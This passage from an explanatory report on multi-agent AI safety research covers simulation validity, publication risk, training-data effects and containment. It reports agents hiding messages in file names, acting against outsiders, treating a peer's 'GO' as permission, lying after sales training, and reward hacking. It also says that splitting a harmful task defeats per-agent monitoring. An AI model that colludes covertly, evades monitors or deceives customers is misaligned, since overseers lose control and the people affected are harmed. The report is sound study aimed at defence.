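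Rehm's experiment is the best evidence for this complaint. In further votes on a fixed expulsion law, he added one short note to the instructions, appealing to something such as duty to the community or self-interest. Depending on the note, between 2.5 and 91 per cent of agents voted for their own removal. The wording mattered most under fatal scarcity, the case a safety researcher most wants to predict. When fish were plentiful, five of these versions produced results within 9 points of each other, but under fatal scarcity their results spanned nearly 90 points.

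Changing the story in a simulation can change the results even when the mathematics stays the same. GovSim's lake, pasture and river scenarios follow the same equations, yet the models did better with fish. Piatti and colleagues suggest that fishing is easier because it involves tracking only one quantity, whereas a shepherd has to think about both sheep and grass. Pricing agents also charged less after a reminder about undercutting. Changing the payoffs can matter too, and in one case it turned an exploitative opponent shaper into a cooperative one.

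A single figure from a multi-agent simulation describes one model with one set of instructions. It still has some value, because deployed agents also have instructions, written by thousands of companies that mostly haven't tested them. Researchers can usefully report the range of results across many reasonable wordings, and which changes in wording push agents towards the worse results.

The measures used in a simulation can also mislead. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together and counted how many of their proposed changes were accepted into the shared program. Older models did badly because their changes kept conflicting. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did much better, but mainly because each agent stuck to its own files and hardly worked with the others. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got its changes accepted. Judged by the count of accepted changes alone,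 all three models would seem to have learned to collaborate.

### Recognising a test and having nothing at stake

Models sometimes recognise that they are in a simulation, as the Claude models did while running their vending machines, and this can distort results in either direction. Fable 5 skipped a payment because the customers weren't real, so it might behave better in a real shop than the simulation suggests. A model that suspects someone is grading its conduct may behave better than it otherwise would. Researchers can't correct for these effects without knowing which is larger.

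No one actually starves in the simulated lake, whereas a deployed agent can harm real people. An agent can only take that harm into account if it believes the people exist. The lack of personal stakes is a weaker objection for language models than for human subjects. Economists usually pay the people in their experiments according to how well they do, because people may be generous with money that isn't real. But a deployed purchasing agent doesn't own the money it spends either, and it won't go hungry if the company fails.

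The summer's incidents suggest that agents can't be relied on to tell an exercise from the real world. The AI Security Institute still doesn't know how far Mythos 5 understood that it was dealing with real people when it acted against them. If a model treats the real world as another exercise, its conduct in exercises becomes better evidence of what it will do outside them, but the model also puts real people at risk.

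Those incidents are also a reason not to read too much into a good score. Mythos 5 nearly always made peace with its copies, but it acted against outsiders in the Institute's tests. Making peace with peers and respecting strangers are different habits, so a test of one is poor evidence about the other. Making peace with a copy may also be unusually easy. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to behave less alike than its own did, since they will have different histories and won't all be Claudes.

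Some simulation results match real events. Pricing software raised margins at German petrol stations when all the local competitors used it, roughly as the simulations would suggest. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group had got past its safeguards by dividing an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate Claude agents. Anderson notes that earlier work on multi-agent security had described attacks of this type. But those warnings came at least as much from reasoning about how groups could go wrong as from any simulation, so they are better evidence that the concern is justified than that simulations can predict real failures.

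Hammond and colleagues recommend studying directly how well tests and simulations match real deployments. A software company could do this fairly easily by using simulated runs to predict how often its agents will overwrite each other's work, then counting how often they do once deployed. The comparison is harder for uses where a trial would be most dangerous. Groups of agents already recommend actions to commanders in battle, according to Hammond and colleagues, and nobody can check a simulated escalation against a sample of real ones.

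Researchers also test some failures much more than others. *Survey of Multi-Agent LLM Evaluations*, a student project posted on LessWrong, found that 26 of 32 papers measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion. The failure that caused the damage in July is among the least tested.

### Weak carry-over lowers both the benefit and the danger

When simulation results carry over poorly to deployment, passing a simulated test is weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose one in five systems would cause serious trouble once deployed. A good test passes 90 per cent of the safe systems and 10 per cent of the dangerous ones, so a system that passes has less than a 3 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the test carries over badly, it might pass 80 per cent of the safe systems and 60 per cent of the dangerous ones. A system that passes would then still have a 16 per cent chance of being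 dangerous, only slightly lower than the 20 per cent chance before the test.

Failing the weak test isn't very informative either, since it raises the chance only to 33 per cent. But a failure comes with a record of how it happened, which an engineer can use to check whether the same thing is possible elsewhere. The engineer doesn't need to know how often simulated agents locked each other out to check whether the agents in a company's codebase could do the same.

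The same weakness counts against critics of this research. If an agent's behaviour in a fishing game depends so heavily on one sentence, an agent that learns to bargain hard in that game may not do so elsewhere. Critics who consider the games too artificial to be informative can't also assume that agents learn a great deal from them. Defenders are tempted to be inconsistent too, by citing cooperation in a simulation as good news but dismissing extortion as a toy result.

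A simulation's findings carry over to real situations that resemble it, but an agent may also carry over skills it learned there. The experiments on lakes, tokens and codebases only tested models that were already trained, so they left no agent more skilled. The danger comes from training, whose effects do seem to carry over to other settings to some extent. Self-play on simple games improved some small models' mathematics, and Anthropic believes that its business training made Claude dishonest in a simulation that another company had built.

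According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, a lack of realistic, reproducible test environments is holding the field back. The Foundation wants environments in which populations of the most advanced agents interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, budgets and ways to communicate. Researchers could learn much more from these about what deployed agents will do, but an agent trained in one would also have practised in conditions much closer to the real world than a simulated lake with five fishermen.

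## Choosing, containing and publishing the research

Anyone who proposes or funds a multi-agent experiment has to weigh how much it would help people prevent harm against how much it would help people or AI systems cause it.

### Seat belts and fast cars

The usual guide for this comparison is differential development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of climate change, where advancing low-emission technologies limits the damage. An earlier version of the paper distinguishes technologies that make another technology less risky from those that can replace it. For instance, a tool that detects extortion would make bargaining agents less risky, while a training method with no extortionate stage could replace a method that has one.

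The Cooperative AI Foundation's course uses the example of seat belts. Fewer people would have died if seat belts had arrived before fast cars, but their importance might have been hard to see before the first accidents. Research on agents has the same problem. According to Anderson, an OpenAI agent used file names to set up a hidden message board during the July 2026 attack. Two years earlier, most funders would probably have seen a proposal for software that searches file names for messages between agents as a waste of money.

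Researchers can partly avoid this by working on protections that would help against many kinds of failure, such as better records of what agents did. They can also start working on a remedy when a minor version of a failure appears. The Foundation advises them to consider the risks when choosing a direction or deciding whether to publish, to consult safety-minded colleagues, and to lean towards caution, because publication often can't be undone.

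### A rough calculation

Suppose a project brings both protection and misuse forward in time. A crude measure of its value is

net value = (months gained for protection × benefit per month) − (months gained for misuse × harm per month)

With invented figures of 12 months for protection and 3 for misuse, this is 12*b* − 3*h*, where *b* is the monthly benefit and *h* the monthly harm. The project does more good than harm only if *h* is less than four times *b*.

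Nobody can measure these quantities for a real project, but the formula helps show which disagreements matter. If there is only an even chance that anyone will adopt the protection, the expected gain falls from 12 months to 6, and the project already does net harm once *h* is more than twice *b*.

The formula also helps assess the reply that companies would do the work anyway. If that shrinks both gains by the same proportion, to 4 months for the protection and 1 month for the dangerous skill, a harmful project is still harmful, because the threshold is still *h* being four times *b*. The reply strengthens the case for a project only if it applies more to the dangerous skill than to the protection. If companies would have built the dangerous skill a month later but neglected the protection, the gains are 12 months and 1 month, and the project is worthwhile unless *h* is more than twelve times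 *b*.

Describing harm as a steady monthly amount works poorly for a catastrophe that happens once and can't be reversed. If a project might contribute to such a catastrophe, a researcher should first ask whether the project could make it more likely at all.

### Widely shared cooperative skill

Dafoe and colleagues have a more general reason for optimism. They propose that widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to be good overall, and call this the Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial. They support it with two theoretical arguments and one from history.

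In the first argument, harm to outsiders is a side effect that the benefits should usually outweigh if nearly everyone becomes better at cooperating. But the size of that harm depends on who cooperates with whom. When the two firms in the earlier pricing example divided the market, their customers lost far more than the firms gained. Better agents might help the customers organise in response, but they wouldn't stop the firms from colluding.

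The historical argument is that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic or rival ones. Single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms and then to colonies, and human tribes gave way to cities, states and global trade. This is suggestive, but many states grew by conquest, and the survival of large groups is weak evidence of how the people they absorbed fared. Dafoe and colleagues also think competition between groups plausibly drove these transitions, so coercion is part of this history.

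The remaining argument is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, while gains in cooperative skill add up. Dafoe and colleagues compare coercion to chess, where neither player gains an advantage if both train equally hard. Under chess's Elo rating system, two players with equal ratings expect to score 50 per cent against each other, and still do if both improve by 200 points. If only one improves, that player expects to score about 76 per cent. A landlord with an expensive negotiating agent would have a similar advantage over a tenant with a free one. Publishing the agent's training method might not remove that advantage, because the tenant would also need the money and skill to use it.

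Destructive threats are a problem even when both sides can make them. In the game of Chicken, for example, giving both drivers the power to commit made crashes more common. Dafoe and colleagues say their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth, and they rely on deterrence to limit other kinds. They point out that nuclear weapons have made the leaders who possess them much more careful. But if both sides' weapons become ten times as destructive, threats must lead to destruction a tenth as often just to keep the expected damage the same. Deterrence might achieve that between states that can identify an attacker, but it is less likely to work on an agent that can hide who runs it.

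The hypothesis is therefore most convincing for skills that reach all sides at about the same time and don't increase the damage a failed negotiation can do. A funder can check whether a proposal meets both conditions.

### Skills that may favour cooperation

Funders could also support work on skills that are much more useful for cooperation than for coercion. The Cooperative AI Foundation says it aims to make faster progress on skills that raise welfare in a wide range of settings than on skills that also help to deceive, manipulate or disempower others. Four candidate skills are promising, though none is clearly safe.

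Dafoe and colleagues favour cheap talk because an agent can ignore it. But a language model may not be able to, since every message enters the same stream of text as the model's instructions and can influence the model once read. In July, one of OpenAI's agents read "GO" from a peer and treated it as permission.

Multilateral contracts need every party's consent, which makes them a poor tool for threats. But they can still harm people who aren't party to them, as price-fixing agreements harm customers. A contract system for agents would need some way to protect outsiders, such as letting an authority inspect the contracts.

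Trusted mediators can help two sides agree without revealing much to each other. Suppose a seller would accept 100 and a buyer would pay 120. Each privately tells the mediator its limit, and the mediator proposes 110. Neither learns the other's limit. But a buyer who claims a limit of 105 may get a price of 102.50, so the buyer still has a reason to lie. A mediator that serves several competing sellers also learns all their limits, which puts it in a good position to run a cartel.

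Surrogate goals, the least familiar of the four, are extra goals given to an agent to draw threats away from what its owner really values. A hospital might have its agent respond to a threat to delete a worthless file exactly as it would respond to a threat to delete patient records. An attacker who believes this can threaten the file and expect the same payment, perhaps with less risk of prison. If the negotiation fails, the hospital loses only the worthless file. But attackers may not believe the agent would respond this way, and if they do, threats could become more common because they are less risky to make. A commenter on *Cooperative AI* who found surrogate goals in the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda thought them promising, but was unsure whether developers would have to build them into an agent early in training.

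### Measuring the side effects

A project that aims at a cooperative skill can also produce unintended gains in general ability, which Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, call "capabilities externalities". Their example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, so a researcher can raise the score on this safety task by building a better classifier. The model is then no safer than ordinary progress would have made it. They recommend that researchers measure general ability alongside safety and show that their method improves the balance between the two.

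For a project that trains agents to keep promises, this would mean running standard mathematics and coding tests before and after training. If the scores rise as much as they would after the same amount of ordinary training, the games have probably added little that developers couldn't get elsewhere.

Researchers need to measure coercive skill as well as general ability, which isn't the main worry about these games. An agent could get much better at winning concessions through threats without getting any better at mathematics. The Cooperative AI Foundation has given 639,830 Swedish kronor to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical ways of measuring coercive skill. The work is clearly useful for protection, but someone who wanted a more coercive agent could use a good measure as a training reward.

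Hendrycks and Mazeika also consider the objection that some safety problems can only be studied in more capable systems. They reply that researchers can work on plenty of neglected safety problems now, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Multi-agent research mostly supports them. Anthropic learned a good deal about how capable models fight by putting three agents in one codebase, and it didn't have to train a model for the experiment.

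### When publication helps defenders

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, but held back the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. Critics drew on computer security, where researchers who find a software flaw normally warn the company that makes the software, then publish the flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, argue that lessons from computer security don't automatically apply to AI.

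Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders because a company can often fix it within weeks, the fix removes the problem completely, and computers can install it automatically. Flaws in physical locks can be harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often more like the lock case because it exploits ordinary habits. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research will do more to help misuse than to prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion doesn't settle whether to publish.

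Findings about agents vary in the same way. When agents flood a system with 30 requests a second, the operator can limit each agent's request rate, so publishing the problem is an easy choice. A technique that makes people give in to an agent's threats has no comparable fix. Price collusion falls in between, since a firm can change how it sets up its pricing agent but may not want to.

Defensive tools can also help attackers. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to help detect such articles. When the team removed the articles its detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. An extortionate agent could similarly train against a published method for recognising extortion until the method no longer works. A regulator might therefore get the best version of a detector before the public does.

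Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that another group would soon publish the same thing. They suggest that researchers instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Researchers who rely on the excuse are in a social dilemma. If ten groups have the same dangerous result and each assumes another will release it, all ten may publish, even if every group would have preferred that none did.

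### Ideas, code and trained models

Researchers can also choose how much to release. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, publication makes the greatest difference to people who can use a discovery but couldn't have made it themselves. A new idea is most useful to highly skilled groups, which can write the code from a description. Released code helps less skilled groups, and a trained model helps those who can't afford to train one.

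With simulated games, holding back the trained model often gives little protection once the code is public, because training can take as little compute as it did in the self-play experiment on tic-tac-toe and poker. Holding back the code gives more protection, at least for a while. The Grover team released its code straight away but at first gave the larger model only to researchers who asked for it. The team released that model publicly several months later.

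A team that trains an extortionate agent as a step toward a cooperative one could publish the final agent, the test results and a description of the hazard, but withhold the extortionate version. This would make the work harder for outsiders to check, though giving another research group private access to everything would solve much of that problem.

### Transcripts that become training data

Fish and colleagues' worry about papers on price collusion also applies to published transcripts of agents lying to each other, which may end up in a later model's training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the general idea by training small language models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of selected text. They changed only what the text contained about AI. One version left out most discussion of AI. Two others added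 invented documents, about 1 per cent of the text, in which AI systems behaved badly in one version and well in the other.

The researchers then described a situation to each model and asked it to choose between two actions, one of them misaligned. The invented documents covered situations like those in one set of questions but not the other. The models chose the misaligned action this often:

| Training text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
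|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The results are better than feared. Bad examples raised the rate of misbehaviour by 6 points in the situations they covered and not at all elsewhere. Even the model that misbehaved 51 per cent of the time showed no clear preference for misbehaviour, since random choices would give 50 per cent. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to other situations.

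The models then went through training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had seen good examples chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. The model that had seen bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary one. But Tice and colleagues report that some other ways of adding bad examples, tried later in training, caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

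These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and training each version several times was too expensive. The amount of text also matters. If the 70,000 messages and files from the Hugging Face incident averaged 500 tokens each, they would come to 35 million tokens, less than a hundredth of what Tice and colleagues added during the main stage of training. Tice and colleagues leave open whether a fixed number of documents would be enough to influence a much larger model.

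Anderson doesn't expect the incident to have a large effect on future models either, though he is almost certain that it will appear in their training data. He is more concerned that if such incidents keep happening and keep reaching the training data, each generation of models might become a little more inclined to form rogue groups. Filtering might not fully prevent this, because a model trained on accounts of the incident may write training text for the next model.

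*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) suggests removing text about AI doom from training data, or otherwise suppressing its influence. It also warns that this could make models worse at helping with alignment research, and proposes a separate, more tightly guarded model for that work. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the good examples often showed an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it. This suggests that a published transcript might do less harm if it comes with an account of what the agent should have done. Nobody has tested this with real transcripts.

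Even good training documents can fail to prevent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good conduct. It then trained the model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, where the model could earn rewards by cheating. The paper reports that the documents did not stop the cheating from leading to broader misalignment. Competitive training may therefore be a greater concern than published transcripts, because what a model earns rewards for may matter more than what it has read.

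Methods for tracing a model's behaviour to particular training examples could settle some of this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists making these methods more efficient as a research frontier. Until they improve, researchers can put raw transcripts in an archive that requires a login and mark them with a unique string that lets developers filter them out of training data. They can publish summaries and selected extracts, which are enough for most readers.

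### Containing agents that have tools

A small network that can only move around a grid and collect apples needs no special containment, but a language model with email, a web browser and the ability to run code does. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe risk as a combination of how dangerous something is, how exposed people are to it and how vulnerable they are. They also list principles from other safety-critical industries, including giving each agent only the permissions it needs, using several layers of defence and preventing any single agent from controlling the whole system.

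In a bargaining experiment, agents can use a simulated email server and play money, without an internet connection. If they need web pages, the researchers can supply saved copies. Apart from the channels under study, each agent should be able to write only to its own storage, because agents can leave messages in any shared place, including file names. Researchers should also erase everything between runs, because in the AI Security Institute's tests, later agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

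Supervision has to cover the agents as a group. Work by Makins and colleagues confirms that dividing up a harmful task defeats monitoring that examines agents one at a time, yet Anderson says that, as far as he knows, every current method works this way. A monitor should therefore read the agents' records together. There should also be a way to stop every agent at once, so that none can restart the others. Before the experiment, someone should check that the tasks are possible, since impossible ones helped set off the events of July.

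These containment measures make the simulation less realistic, so a team may learn less from it. As a compromise, the team can start with weak models and few tools, then add one tool at a time once the agents have behaved as expected. Containment no longer protects people once the team releases a trained model.

### What funders require

Funders are well placed to insist on such precautions because researchers need their money before they begin. But in their public calls, they ask more consistently whether a project is needed than whether it is dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) had two stages, and applicants first submitted a proposal of up to two pages. Those who passed the first stage received detailed feedback and could revise their plans before the final decision, which would be a good time to change a risky design. The Foundation tries to avoid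 funding work that would probably happen soon without its support, and says it is unlikely to fund research aimed at commercially valuable results.

That rule keeps the Foundation away from much of the work that would speed up AI companies, but it doesn't screen out dangerous research. When nobody else would do a project, the funder is responsible for all of its harm as well as its benefit.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for PhD fellowships was more direct. According to Granted AI, a site that lists funding opportunities, the call asked applicants whether their research might cause harm, such as by contributing to more dangerous systems, and whether they could reduce the risk. In 2026 the Foundation joined Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others in a larger call offering up to $1 million per project. The Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations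 for judging proposals, including scientific quality, potential impact and cost. None specifically mentions misuse, although individual funders may add conditions to an award.

A funder could ask for one more page stating which skills the agents will gain, how the team will test for coercion, what tools the agents will have, and what the team will release. It would also help reviewers compare very different projects, such as a benchmark and a training algorithm.

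### Welfare Diplomacy

Ordinary Diplomacy rewards conquest because the first player to control 18 supply centres wins. DARPA has funded work on AI players of the game partly to learn about deception. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changed the rules so that all players could do well. At the end of each year, a player receives one point for every supply centre it controls beyond its number of military units. With six centres and two units, it gets four points. The game ends after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

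The researchers chose these rules with differential development in mind. They wanted skilled play to depend more on cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or on alliances against the rest. In a simplified version with at least six players, they proved that all the players can disarm early without any having a reason to break the arrangement. The benchmark reduces the need for coercion but doesn't remove it, because peace still depends on the threat that the others will seize the centres of anyone who cheats.

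Mukobi and colleagues tested existing language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, without training them further. The models took fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy, and most groups earned high welfare by disarming together. But the models were easy to exploit, because a player that kept its army could attack its unarmed neighbours. The models date from 2023, so the method is now more useful than the scores.

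Publishing this project in full was a good decision. The project made no agent more capable, it identified a weakness that developers could test for, and a hostile reader would learn little from the rules of a board game. Training agents on the game would need a separate decision, because each player's only goal is to score points for itself, and an agent that trained against unarmed neighbours could learn to invade them. Anyone who trains an agent on the game should check for this before releasing it.

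### An opponent-shaping algorithm

Suppose a team wants to build an opponent-shaping algorithm for large language models that negotiate in ordinary language. The algorithm could help two companies' agents escape mutual defection or teach one to exploit the other, depending largely on the payoffs.

Publishing another variation for small matrix games would add little risk, because the basic method has been public since 2017. A version that works through conversation would add more. It would be most useful to groups that can run such training but couldn't have invented the method, and the agents it was used against would have no easy defence. They could refuse to adapt to their opponents, but they would then lose much of their ability to cooperate.

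The team should therefore begin with small networks and measure how the trained agents treat naive opponents, not only each other. It could reasonably move to capable language models if the agents stop exploiting naive opponents and a method for detecting extortion still works on these agents. If the exploitation continues, the team can publish that finding and hold back the code. A funder might also ask who could use the algorithm, since the argument that gains from coercion cancel out fails if only a few large companies can afford the algorithm.

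### A competitive sales-tuning study

A third team might train models to win customers from each other and check whether they begin to lie, as El and Zou did. The study would make the models worse on purpose, but there is still a good argument for running it. Companies already have an incentive to train sales agents on what sells, and they don't need a paper to do it. The dangerous part of the project would therefore probably happen anyway, while the measurement of dishonesty might not.

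The finding would also help developers. A developer that learns its reward encourages false claims can change the reward or remove the training, as Anthropic did with its business training. Customers have much less protection, because they can't check every claim a persuasive agent makes. The team should therefore use simulated customers, publish its results and its tests for dishonesty, and keep the trained models private.

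If several sales agents shared a commission, the team would also need to check whether they free-ride, claim credit falsely or hide their work so that teammates can't copy it. Anderson warns that rewarding agents for how much they seem to have contributed could encourage this behavior. To find out whether competition causes the lying, the team should also train a comparison group on the same products and the same number of examples, but reward it for accurate descriptions instead of sales.
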